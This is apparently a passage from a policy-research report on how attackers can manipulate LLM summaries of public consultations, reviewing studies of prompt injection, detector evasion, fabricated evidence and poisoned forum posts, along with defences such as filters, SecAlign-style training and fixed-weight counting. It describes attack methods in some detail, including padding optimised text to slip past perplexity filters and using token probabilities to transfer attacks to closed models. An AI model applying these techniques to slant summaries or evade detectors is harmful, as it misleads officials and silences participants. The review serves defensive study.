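### What shuffling can and cannot do

Shuffling stops an attacker from choosing a position, which helps if the attack's success depends on position. How much it does varies by model and task. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) hid readable injections in long documents. In code review, the injections succeeded 53% of the time at the front and 87% at the end. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attempts to plant false memories in AI assistants through documents they read. Against Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, the planted text worked far better inside the document than at its very beginning. GPT-5.5 resisted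 much more often, and position made only a modest difference. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that attack success barely changed across all 24 orders in which an AI agent could read four sources.

Shuffling should help in online shopping, for example. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), three products, each with a different kind of added text, competed for the top place in a model's recommendations. Review-style text put its product first in over 70% of cases when the model read it first, but less often when it came later. Optimised strings did worst in every order, so machine-tuned text is not always the most effective. A random order may therefore hurt a seller who uses review-style text more than one who uses an optimised string.

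Repetition makes shuffling stronger against attacks that depend on position. Suppose an operator runs a summary five times, shuffling the submissions each time, and keeps the verdict that most runs reach. An attack that works in 30% of orderings would change the majority verdict only about 16% of the time, but one that works in 99% of orderings would change it almost every time. Wang and colleagues tried a similar defence, running the model 50 times, leaving out one random review each time, and following the majority. The attack still succeeded in 99.3% of cases, because each run had only a 1% chance of leaving out the attacker's review.

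The Department for Transport's tool CAT, which makes repeated shuffled passes, could be vulnerable to this. A submission that works in any position could put its topic on one batch's list in every pass. Honest topics that few people raise may appear in only some passes, so the planted topic could look more reliable than they do. Nobody has published a test of this on CAT. Shuffling is still worth doing for fairness, because Ma found in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Flash favours the first article it reads even when every text is honest.

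### Closed and newer models

With a closed model, the attacker cannot compute the loss, so they have to fit the text to open models and hope it also works on the closed one. Wang and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, which DSIT named in May 2025 as the model for Consult. Texts fitted to between one and four open models succeeded in at most 3% of trials, and a text fitted to five succeeded in 24%.

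They then used the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which GPT-4o's programming interface can return. With about 120,000 queries to guide the search, the success rate rose to 95.2%, and the resulting text also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87.3% of trials. An attacker could send those queries from a private account, so a public body using the same model would see no sign of the preparation. This method is much harder if the provider does not return token probabilities.

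Later work found much less transfer. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) optimised strings against a small Qwen model, then tried them on other models, using only tasks where the strings had worked on the small one. The strings succeeded in 22% to 36% of trials on larger Qwen models, under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports a similar gap between models for five odd-looking strings, each tried on 949 combinations of tasks. Each string succeeded on two to six combinations with GPT-5-nano and 16 to 70 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

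Differences between the tests may explain some of the conflict between these results and ObliInjection's. Hofer and colleagues used a single source model, and ObliInjection also failed completely on GPT-4o when fitted to only one. Hofer and colleagues also targeted AI agents that had to take a specific action, such as sending an email with the right contents, which is harder to bring about than a fixed sentence. None of these later studies repeats ObliInjection's hundred-review test on a model released in 2026, and most of ObliInjection's targets date from 2024 and 2025. The risk is clearest for an operator that runs an open model, because an attacker can download the same model and fit a text to it.

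Some injections still work on newer models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, injections succeeded in 8.4% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Hofer and colleagues had one language model write readable injections and revise them based on the target's replies. On GPT-5, these succeeded in about 5% of trials, but at least one of four independent attempts succeeded on 30% of the tasks. Most of the successful injections looked like ordinary documents in which the harmful step seemed part of the job.

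### Strange reviews and blunt summaries

An optimised review usually contains fragments that make no sense to a person. The researchers adapted their attack to get past two automatic detectors, which then missed most of the optimised reviews, but they did not test whether people would notice the fragments. Someone who read such a review probably would, but in a large consultation, people who read only a small random sample of submissions are unlikely to come across it.

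The output would also attract attention, because an official who expects a page of themes and gets one sentence will look for a fault. In this form, the attack is therefore better at disabling a summary than at quietly slanting it. The objective allows other outputs, and the researchers obtained "amazing" and "average" verdicts about as easily as "useless" ones. They also made the models give chosen answers to unrelated classification questions in 94% to 98% of trials. But all these outputs were short. A believable page-long summary contains hundreds of tokens, and the attacker would have to choose every one in advance without having read the other submissions.

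A topic list may be an easier target than a full summary, because a short list can look normal without referring to anyone else's text. Theme mapping is harder to attack this way in a pipeline like Consult's, because the output must include the identifiers of the other answers in the prompt. The attacker does not know those identifiers, so cannot write the desired output in advance.

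## Filtering and restructuring submissions before they are combined

An operator can defend against injected instructions by deleting suspicious submissions, using a model trained to ignore instructions in the submissions, or reducing each submission to a few fixed fields before combining them. Detection and training can sharply cut the success of standard injections, but reducing submissions to fixed fields has had mixed results so far. Attackers who know the defence succeed much more often, and a false statement that contains no instruction usually gets past these defences.

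### Detecting and deleting suspect texts

A detector reads one submission at a time and returns a verdict, sometimes with a reason. The pipeline removes flagged texts and passes on the rest unchanged. Gudiño and colleagues, who attacked the consensus statements of small British groups, made a detector the first layer of their defence. They used GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open model that classifies texts according to a policy the operator writes. Their policy covered instructions to amplify a view, change the subject or ignore other people's opinions. They replaced each flagged text with the tag "Opinion Deleted".

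The detector flagged 99.31% of 10,926 injected texts and none of 753 honest opinions. But the injected texts came from only a few dozen templates with different policies filled in, and the templates state their instructions fairly openly. The researchers consider detection insufficient because an attacker can design a text to evade a publicly known detector, and because detectors still do little against attacks that look like scrambled code.

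Wang and colleagues tested two other detectors on their optimised product reviews. One flags any text whose perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model, exceeds a threshold. The other, DataSentinel, gives a model the submission and an instruction to repeat a secret key. If the key is missing from the answer, the submission has probably diverted the model. To get past the perplexity test, they put an ordinary review in front of the optimised text, which made the whole less surprising on average. During the search for optimised text, they also discarded every candidate that DataSentinel flagged. The perplexity test then missed 92.6% of the attack reviews, and DataSentinel missed 79.6%. The reviews still took over the summary in 85.5% to 100% of trials, depending on the model.

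*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared four detectors on summarising several news articles, a task close to aggregation. With no defence, a plain injection succeeded in 80% of cases on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. DataSentinel reduced this to 20%, PIGuard to 54% and PromptGuard to 64%. The researchers then had a small language model disguise the injection, for example as an author's note, and revise it after each failure, making it subtler if the detector had caught it and more forceful if the summarising model had not followed it. This attack succeeded in 45% of cases against DataSentinel, 82% against PIGuard and 99% against PromptGuard. The fourth detector, AttentionTracker, stopped every attack, but it also rejected so many honest inputs that the average quality score of the summaries fell from 0.19 to 0.03 without an attack.

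### What false alarms cost

Suppose a consultation receives 50,000 honest submissions, about as many as the Independent Water Commission did, and its detector wrongly flags 0.5% of them. Automatically deleting flagged submissions would remove 250 honest ones. If the consultation also receives ten attacks and the detector catches them all, 96% of the 260 deleted submissions are honest. That percentage depends little on how many of the attacks the detector catches, because there are so few.

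A filter that raises no false alarms in a test could still flag many honest people in a large consultation. With no false alarms in 753 texts, the true rate could still be about 0.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 200 people in a consultation with 50,000 honest submissions. The rate can also change from one set of texts to another. Wang and colleagues set their perplexity threshold so that it flagged fewer than 1% of one set of 10,000 honest reviews, but it flagged 3.6% of another set. In the same consultation, a 3.6% rate would flag 1,800 people, and DataSentinel's rate of 0.2% would flag 100.

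False alarms are unlikely to hit people at random. The policy that Gudiño and colleagues gave their detector forbids participants to mention AI or any technical process in the system. Someone who writes "I hope a person reads this and not a computer" breaks that rule, as do many sensible answers to a consultation about AI. Wrongly deleting 250 of 50,000 submissions at random would barely change any percentage in the final report, but if all 250 came from a group of 1,000 people who objected to the use of AI, the count for that objection would drop by a quarter.

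Other detectors would probably wrongly flag other kinds of writers. A perplexity test may flag misspellings, dialect, a mixture of languages or dense technical vocabulary. Gudiño and colleagues also tried a grammar-based detector, which flagged any text with more than one imperative phrase. It performed worse than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, and it would flag an ordinary comment such as "Scrap this plan and build homes instead". None of these studies reports which kinds of writers the false alarms affected, so an operator would have to measure this on its own submissions.

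Human review is practical at these rates. At two minutes each, one person could read 260 flagged texts in less than nine hours. By comparison, experts spent 22 hours checking Consult's results for the water consultation. A reviewer can also delete an injected line and keep the rest of the comment. For the resident who opposes the street closure and tells the AI to report widespread opposition, deleting the whole comment would also remove the resident's own opinion from the count.

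Contributors also need notice of deletions, because they cannot contest a deletion they don't know about. An operator can write to those who left an address and, for anonymous submissions, publish a list of deletions with reasons. A detailed explanation would help an attacker revise the text, but a notice can quote the suspect passage without revealing the detector's score. Deleting text without notice would also make it harder for officials to show that they had considered every response.

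Automatic deletion also gives attackers a way to remove their opponents' submissions. An attacker could slip a sentence about AI into a template letter that opponents are sharing, and the detector would delete every submission copied from it.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

A model with trained resistance receives all the submissions, including the hostile ones, and should treat everything in them as material for its task. The method in *StruQ* (2024) has two parts. A program in front of the model puts the operator's instruction and the data into separate sections, marked with reserved tokens, and removes those tokens from the data so that a contributor cannot fake a new section. The developers then train the model on examples in which the data contain an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. If *x* is such a prompt and *y*₊ is the answer to the operator's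 instruction, training makes this loss as small as possible:

*L* = −log *P*(*y*₊ | *x*)

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, saw a gap in this objective. A classifier with two labels cannot make one more likely without making the other less likely. A language model has countless possible outputs, so raising the probability of the right answer need not lower the probability of the attacker's. SecAlign therefore also shows the model the answer to the injected instruction, *y*₋, and trains it to prefer *y*₊:

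*L* = −log σ( β log [*P*(*y*₊ | *x*) / *P*₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [*P*(*y*₋ | *x*) / *P*₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

Here *P*₀ is the probability under the model before this training, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the injected answer, relative to the starting model. The examples need no human labelling, because the developers inserted the injection and know which answer is wrong.

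Chen and colleagues trained a model on only two simple kinds of injection. Handwritten attacks never succeeded against it, even kinds it had not seen, and optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. But Wang and colleagues report that ObliInjection, the attack with one optimised review among a hundred, succeeded 77.9% of the time against a StruQ version of Llama 3 8B and 63.8% of the time against a SecAlign version. The front-end program removed the reserved tokens from their text, so they used other tokens that the model represents in almost the same way.

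They also trained the SecAlign model further on 5,000 examples, half of which contained ten reviews and one attack. This lowered the attack's success rate to 53.3%, but the rate rose to 81.0% when the attacker built the text in a slightly different form. Labelling each review with words such as "Review 12 says:" barely helped any of the seven ordinary models, and the attack still succeeded in 96.3% of trials.

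Training a model to resist attacks can also make it worse at its job. In Geng and colleagues' comparison, the adaptive attack succeeded 21% of the time on average against a later version called SecAlign++, the lowest rate for any defense except AttentionTracker. But with no attack present, SecAlign++ averaged 0.58 across 13 sets of tasks, compared with 0.74 for the undefended model. On the news summaries, its quality did not suffer, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 44% of cases.

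Providers of closed models also train them to resist injection, with very different results. When models answered questions about a passage, Geng and colleagues' plain injections succeeded in 31% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% with GPT-5 and 83% with Gemini 3 Pro.

### Reducing each text to fixed fields

A pipeline can also keep the original wording away from the step that combines submissions. A model reads each submission separately and fills in a form, and later steps receive only the forms. If the form has a single field for a stance of −1, 0 or +1, an injected command can at worst misstate its own author's stance. But the field cannot hold anything else the person wrote, so someone who would accept closing the shopping street only at weekends is recorded as a supporter, an opponent or "unclear". A longer form can record more, but only the kinds of ideas its designers foresaw.

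As a compromise, the second layer of Gudiño and colleagues' defence uses a classifier to assign each opinion a stance and a separate language model to list the participant's reasons as bullet points. The public should not have access to that language model, so that attackers cannot practise on it, but the experiment used GPT-4.1 Nano as a stand-in. Since the bullet points are free text, an instruction or an invented statistic may survive in them. The researchers also warn that the model may lose nuance, change the emphasis or add reasons the participant never gave.

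The third layer trains the model that writes the consensus statement. For each training prompt, the model writes six statements, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A statement scores well if it follows the required format, resembles the statement the same group would get without an attack, and matches the sign of the net position. The prompt instructs the model to list each participant's stance and add them up before writing the statement.

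Detection and structured fields together gave uneven gains, and sometimes did worse than no defence when groups were almost evenly split. Reinforcement training produced most of the improvement and raised the agreement rate across most of the range. With all three layers, the agreement rate reached 100% for supporting attacks on groups that opposed a policy and for critical attacks on groups that favoured it. These combinations had been the most damaging. The rate was much lower in other cases. In groups with a clear position, nearly all the remaining errors made the statement unclear, and very few reversed the group's view.

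The researchers also tested preference training like SecAlign's, followed by reinforcement learning, in place of the full defence. The results varied widely and were repeatedly worse than with no defence.

In evenly split groups, the full defence still turned some unclear positions into clear verdicts. Some of these verdicts could be arithmetically correct. If a group has two supporters, two opponents and one undecided member, deleting one person at random leaves one side ahead in four cases out of five. But unclear positions also became clear verdicts without an attack. The training prompt may contribute, because its output template offers only "agree" or "disagree" as the final verdict, and both of its worked examples end with a clear verdict.

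The defended system also changed its answer when there was no attack. For most net positions, this happened in fewer than 20% of cases, or fewer than about 10% if unclear cases are excluded. Near a net position of −0.5, the rate rose to between 55% and 80%. Gudiño and colleagues describe these groups as the most contested, but a group with three opponents and one supporter also has a net position of −0.5, and it has a clear majority against. A group of five cannot have exactly this value, so the peak may come from a small number of groups of four or six. Even the lower rates are a problem if attacks are rare, because the defence could then change more honest results than it protects.

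Much of this training teaches the model to add up the numbers that the classifier has already given the participants. A few lines of ordinary code could compute the net position exactly and show the model which side is ahead. The researchers did not compare their training with this simpler design.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed that adaptive attackers could defeat 12 published defences, including StruQ and a later version of SecAlign, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Later work shows progress against human attackers but not against the strongest automated ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that injections people wrote for a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some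 Claude models.

Kurakin and colleagues then had 16 AI agents search together for injections that would make an AI assistant use a particular tool, sharing notes as they worked. The agents and their target both ran on Gemini 4 Argon, without Google's additional safeguards. With up to 320 attempts per scenario, the agents succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios. Against six other models, including three Chinese open models, they succeeded in 90 to 99. The agents could see how the target responded to each attempt. Someone who answers a consultation usually can't, unless they rehearse on a copy of the pipeline.

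Testing against a fixed list of known attacks therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over several defences for Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases and the best adaptive one in 41.8%. Some of that gap may be due to case selection, since the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable. A failed attack also doesn't prove that a defence is safe. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another trained defence, reports that an automated attack made no progress in most set-ups, but does not count this as evidence of resistance because the attack's search had received no signal to learn from.

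### Why limits on actions do not protect a summary

Engineers can protect an AI agent by limiting what it may do, even when an injection manipulates its model's output. For example, ordinary code can stop an email assistant from sending anything to an unknown address, whatever the model's input contains. Wang and colleagues point out that such limits do not apply to tasks like summarising reviews, where the model need not act on anything outside the summary. The harm is the distorted summary, and the operator cannot block the summary because producing it is the task.

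Checks on the output have a similar limit. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups that tried to extract secrets from a model. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked the model's output, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Code can search an answer for a known secret, but a slanted summary contains no particular string to search for. An aggregator's code can check that the numbers in a summary match the theme counts, but it can't check whether the summary is fair.

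### A municipal assistant in Spain

Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, tested defences on a prototype they built, which reads an application for municipal aid, summarises it, checks the requirements and proposes a decision to an official. The prototype used the rules of three real schemes: a housing allowance, a grant for small businesses and emergency social aid. The 150 attacks covered every combination of six objectives, five delivery routes and five styles of wording. The researchers ran each attack on four models under five conditions (no defence, each of three defences alone, and all three combined), for a total of 3,000 attack evaluations, and ran another 1,000 evaluations on honest applications.

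The table shows the attack success rates for all six objectives together and for three of them. It also shows the share of honest applications for which every checked field was correct. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | All attacks | Send file to the wrong place | Insert fraudulent payment or contact details | Falsify the summary | Honest applications correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 38 | 26 | 8 | 80.5 |
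| Markers throughout the applicant's text | 11.5 | 33 | 13 | 3 | 59.0 |
| Delimiters and a ranking of instructions | 10.8 | 26 | 12 | 6 | 78.0 |
| Filter that screens the text first | 5.3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 80.5 |
| All three | 2.3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 59.0 |

The combined defence stopped the most attacks, but its markers made the models misread many honest applications. The filter alone did just as well against misrouting, with no measurable downside. Overall attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 15.1% depending on the model. Attacks in visible free text succeeded most often, at 12.5%, compared with 4.7% for hidden text and metadata. The most frequent successes were less harmful than some rarer ones. On the researchers' harm scale from 0 to 4, successful misrouting averaged 1, while fraudulent payment details and leaks of internal rules averaged 4.

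None of the defences did much to prevent falsified summaries. Most of the successful attacks of this kind contained no command. The attacker put a plausible false number, such as a lower income, in an attachment, and the model reported it instead of the correct figure on the official form. A filter that looks for instructions would miss such an attack, which may explain why the defences made so little difference. Cisneros-González and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, because each figure for a single objective and defence is based on only 100 attempts and their automatic judge misclassified some accurate summaries as falsified. They also used a fixed set of attacks, so an adaptive attacker might succeed more often in all of the tests.

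They recommend checking each summary against the official fields. That would work for an applicant's income, but a consultation has no official record of whether a street closure would delay ambulances. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that defences against injection cannot catch such false claims reliably. When they planted false statements in passages that a model used to answer questions, the attack succeeded in 81% of cases, both with no defence and with PIGuard. SecAlign++ reduced the rate to 58% and DataSentinel to 44%. Only AttentionTracker reduced it further, but it also rejected almost every honest input.

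## Persuasive and false content without instructions

The false income figure that misled the Spanish municipal assistant was an ordinary statement in an attachment. A contributor to a consultation can likewise write a submission that never addresses the model but takes up more of the summary than one person's view should. In the street-closure example, an opponent might write 900 words where most residents write 30, sign as a retired paramedic, cite the invented fire-brigade study and state everything with certainty. An honest resident could have written every sentence, so a filter that looks for instructions would find none.

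A summariser has to pick out the points that matter. In honest text, length, credentials, figures and confidence are reasonable clues, but an attacker can easily fake them. Such clues influenced models in experiments, but the effect varied widely between models and tasks, and none of the experiments used a real consultation.

### One decision from five peers

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a "representative" model that answered multiple-choice questions after reading the answers and reasons of five other models, its peers. Some peers were hostile, meaning they were instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer, while the rest tried to answer correctly. The representative saw the five opinions in random order and was not told which peers were hostile. The experiments varied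 the number and ability of the hostile peers and the length and style of their arguments.

The table shows the representative's accuracy, in per cent, when it ran on Qwen2.5 14B, an open model. The short-story questions are about a man and a woman, and the answer, such as who started a fight, is in the text. The exam questions cover science, mathematics and engineering.

| Hostile peers (of five) | Short stories | Exam questions |
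|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 42.5 |
| One, writing one sentence | 81.4 | 42.8 |
| One, writing three paragraphs | 71.9 | 42.5 |
| Two, one sentence each | 65.1 | 40.8 |
| Three, one sentence each | 40.2 | 26.5 |
| Three, one sentence each, on a weaker model | 55.7 | 31.3 |

On the stories, lengthening the arguments from an average of 53 words to 254 lowered accuracy by more than nine points, over half the effect of adding a second hostile peer. On the exam questions, length made almost no difference. These figures support a weaker claim than Ko and colleagues' conclusion that verbosity can be as disruptive as extra adversaries. Longer arguments can also contain more reasons, so the test does not separate the effect of length from that of content.

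The study uses a model's ability as a proxy for perceived expertise, assuming that more capable models write arguments that sound more expert. Hostile peers running the 14B model did more damage than peers running its smaller 7B version. But GPT-4o, though more capable, was less effective against the 14B representative than another copy of the 14B model. With three hostile peers, the representative's accuracy across all exam subjects was 35.1% against GPT-4o and 31.3% against the copy. The researchers suggest that text in a model's own style sways it more. If so, an attacker who knows which model an aggregator uses could use the same model to write the submission.

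In the test of style, three hostile peers appealed to credentials, logic or emotion. They did no more harm to the 7B representative than "neutral" hostile peers did. With the 14B model, appeals to credentials and logic lowered accuracy on exam questions, and all three styles lowered it by up to seven points on stories that leave the answer open. On stories that state the answer, style had no effect. The comparison probably understates the effect of style, because the "neutral" peers were also told to be persuasive and allowed to invent sources.

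Stronger representatives lost less accuracy when there was a single hostile peer. GPT-4o's accuracy on humanities questions was 66% with no hostile peers, 65% with one, 52% with three and 23% with five. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini lost little accuracy with one or two hostile peers but much of it with three or more.

As in a consultation, one model reads several views and produces one conclusion, but these questions have right answers. A model that follows three wrong peers out of five makes a mistake, whereas a summary should report a majority against a street closure if three of five residents oppose it. The results on numbers are therefore weak evidence about the manipulation of opinion summaries. The results on length and ability are more relevant because the number of peers on each side stays the same.

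### Invented evidence

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared false evidence directly with instructions. It tested 13 models that search the web before recommending a product or service, using 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each attack replaced one or three of the ten search results with pages promoting a chosen brand.

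One experiment compared an instruction telling the model what to recommend with false evidence written in the third person, each placed in the same hidden parts of a web page. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the instruction succeeded on one of the 44 questions (2.3%) and the evidence on eight (18.2%). Most models resisted both, so the average success rates across all 13 were only 0.3% for the instruction and 2.4% for the evidence.

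Visible evidence worked better. A single page made to look like an institution's, with invented credentials and academic formatting, succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average and 27.3% with Gemini 3 Flash. Several pages that supported one another succeeded even more often on average. Across all attacks, the success rate ranged from zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash, so the choice of model mattered more than the type of attack. Even when the false institution did not win a recommendation, it noticeably moved the answer towards the attacker's claim in about one case in ten.

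These models had to make a recommendation, so they had to choose which sources to rely on, whereas a summariser can report a claim without endorsing it. But authority is easier to claim in a consultation, where a contributor only has to type "as a retired paramedic", than on a web page, which needs a plausible address to look official.

A second study, *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger effects, but its method includes instructions. The researchers collected 729 misleading statements, from stereotypes to false medical claims, and had a language model rewrite each one with invented statistics, case studies and authoritative phrasing. They then put the result into another model's prompt with a related question, and GPT-4o scored how far the answer supported the original statement, from 1 (contradicts it) to 10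 (fully supports it). The average score rose from 1.9 to 7.5 for GPT-4o and from 2.2 to 7.9 for DeepSeek-V3. On a sample of 33 statements, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.2 under attack.

The prompt also told the model to begin its answer with the statement, support it and avoid contradicting it. When the researchers kept these commands but replaced the elaborate evidence with a short supporting sentence, the score fell from 7.8 to 2.3 for statements about gender, but only from 9.0 to 8.2 for claims about brands. Elaborate evidence therefore made the most difference on sensitive subjects, where models agree less readily. When the researchers kept the evidence and removed the commands, the attack also became weaker, because the model tended to quote the evidence as somebody's claim instead of adopting it. A consultation resembles the version without commands, so the headline scores overstate what false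 evidence alone would do there.

### Recommendations planted in user posts

Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many web searches and write a report with sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, gave three open agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and investments. For each topic, they found the user-written page that a system retrieved most often, typically a Reddit thread. They added about 13 words promoting a fictional product or business to the search engine's short extract from that page. They changed only the copy that the agents received, so nothing false appeared online.

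| System | Runs that retrieved the planted text (%) | Reports naming the fictional item, all runs (%) | Reports naming it, runs that retrieved the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |

The last column is the closest to a consultation, because an aggregator is supposed to read every submission. The attack also worked when the agents read whole threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the reports that could have used it named the fictional item.

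Planted text could be short. For questions about cancelling a cable contract, eight words got the item into 15% to 43% of exposed reports from STORM and Co-STORM. A sentence of about 21 words raised this to 89% and 100%, and longer texts added little or nothing. How often the item appeared also depended on the subject. A fictional roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of exposed reports, depending on the system, and a fictional cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%.

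Standard detectors helped little because the planted text was more fluent than genuine posts, so a filter that removes surprising text would have deleted more genuine posts than planted ones. A research agent can avoid the problem by ignoring user-written sites, and doing so barely lowered the measured quality of one system's reports. A consultation cannot do this because it has to consider what the public writes. Several online communities told the researchers that people were already planting such posts, and a forum on medical supplements changed its moderation practices.

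All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and the test counted any mention of the fictional item as a success. This measure does not suit a consultation, where a summary may properly mention one resident's idea and the harm depends on how it presents that idea. In one example, the report described a restaurant in Austin as "highly recommended" on the basis of a single planted sentence.

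### Summaries of arguments and measures of opinion

Whether a summary gives one person too much weight depends on its purpose. A summary of arguments sets out the reasons for and against a proposal, and may rightly give a strong reason more space than a weak one. A measure of opinion shows how many people hold each view, so the quality of their reasons should not affect the count.

Suppose the city receives 100 comments on closing the shopping street. Seventy people support the closure in a line or two, mostly because they want less noise. Twenty-nine oppose it because of parking or trade. One more opponent explains over two pages that the street is the only ambulance route to a care home, and she is right. The model writes:

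*The leading issue is emergency access, because the closure would cut the only ambulance route to a care home. Commenters also discussed noise, parking and trade.*

This is a good summary for the engineer who has to revise the plan, because the ambulance route is the problem to solve first. The same two sentences are badly misleading if the council publishes them as an account of what residents think. Readers will take "leading" to mean "most common", although only one person raised the issue, and they will not learn that 70 people support the closure. If the opponent wrote two pages to create that impression, she has manipulated the measure of opinion without making a false statement. If the care home has another ambulance route, the summary fails for both purposes.

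The table sets out which changes in the submissions should affect each kind of output.

| Change in the submissions | Summary of arguments | Measure of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a new and relevant reason | Should change | Should stay the same |
| Someone makes the same point at greater length | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |
| More people hold the same view for the same reason | Should stay the same | Should change |
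| Someone adds an invented study | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |

A list of themes with counts mixes the two. In Consult, writing more about lost trade does not raise that theme's count, but a contributor who lists ten concerns adds to ten counts, while one with a single strong concern adds to only one. Consult also searches for detailed evidence, which is useful for a summary of arguments, but an invented study could easily qualify as such evidence.

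Models allocate space in summaries unreliably even when nobody is attacking them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and found that model summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that when models summarised European Parliament debates in one pass, they under-represented speakers from the middle of the debate. So the amount of space a view receives in a summary is poor evidence of its merit or its support.

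### Where advocacy ends

Consultations invite people to persuade, so a charity that pays a policy officer to write a well-sourced response is doing what the government asked for, even if its response influences the summary more than a resident's two lines. On a permissive view, any truthful submission is advocacy, including one that a language model helped to write. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that deliberative forums often favour formal reasoning over personal stories, and suggests that models could turn those stories into structured arguments. This makes the process fairer for people whose experience officials would otherwise overlook. Yang and colleagues also had a model make statements sound more academic and data-driven, but their model invented the data.

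A stricter view is that even a truthful comment can be manipulative. Someone could test versions of it on a copy of the pipeline and send the one that gets the most space in the summary, perhaps because it is padded or resembles the model's own style. A careful official would not give the comment more weight for either reason. This suggests asking whether the text would persuade such an official for the same reason that it influences the model. That test catches padding, but it leaves some cases unresolved, because false credentials and vivid rhetoric can sway officials too, and some people could afford better writers long before language models existed.

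Exaggeration and insincerity are harder to classify. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) name strategic behaviour as an open risk for the Habermas Machine, which some of them helped to develop. The system relies on people stating their real preferences. A resident who would accept a weekend closure might claim to reject any closure, hoping to move the compromise closer to what she wants. Her statement contains no fact to check, and a neighbour who sincerely rejects any closure might write the same words.

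Tessler and colleagues do not treat all such behaviour as harmful, since strategic voting can sometimes encourage coalitions and consensus. But they expect its effects to be hard to predict in a complex AI system, and think some participants could learn to steer the system through repeated use. They call for adversarial testing, rules that encourage honesty, and ways to detect insincere opinions. Detection looks the least promising, because the text alone may show no sign of insincerity. An operator can reasonably prohibit invented evidence and false credentials, but it is more practical to design the pipeline so that length, style and exaggeration give a submission little advantage.

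### Attribution, fact-checking and fixed weights

One defense is to attribute each claim to its author. "Closing the street would delay ambulances by four minutes" becomes "One of 1,000 commenters, who says she is a retired paramedic, cites a study that found a four-minute delay." An official can see that the claim comes from one person and ask for the study. Models do not attribute claims reliably unless the pipeline makes them. In a sample of 20 topics, Yang and colleagues found that only 5% of the answers under their attack attributed the claim to an outside source, compared with 70% when the planted text was a short supporting sentence. A link to the source is not enough either, because the report that called the fictional restaurant "highly recommended" cited the Reddit page. Ordinary code can attach the number of submissions behind each claim, so the count does not depend on the model's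 wording.

Attribution does not establish whether a claim is true. Tessler and colleagues designed the Habermas Machine to put fair aggregation ahead of judging the substance of opinions, so any fact-checking would have to be a separate step. They suggest a process like Community Notes on X, in which participants add context to disputed claims and the system shows the notes that gain broad agreement. They also warn that efforts to improve the quality of a debate can unfairly silence minority views. A separate check at least leaves a record that others can dispute, which they would not have if the summariser dropped doubtful claims without saying so.

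Planted pages can mislead an automated fact-checker that searches the web. When Chen and colleagues prompted models to scrutinise and compare sources, the attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main test, but it wrongly rejected a real AI agent platform or its add-ons in eight of ten tests that contained no attack. A checker this suspicious might also reject true local knowledge that appears nowhere online, so labelling unverified claims is safer than deleting them. Many submissions also consist of values and predictions, which a web search cannot verify.

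The most direct way to protect a measure of opinion is to fix each person's weight before the model reads the text. The city can ask everyone to tick "support", "oppose" or "unsure", count the ticks with ordinary code, and use the model only to summarise the reasons. The opponent's 900 words then count as one tick. If there is only free text, the city can have each submission labelled separately, so that a long or confident text affects only its own label.

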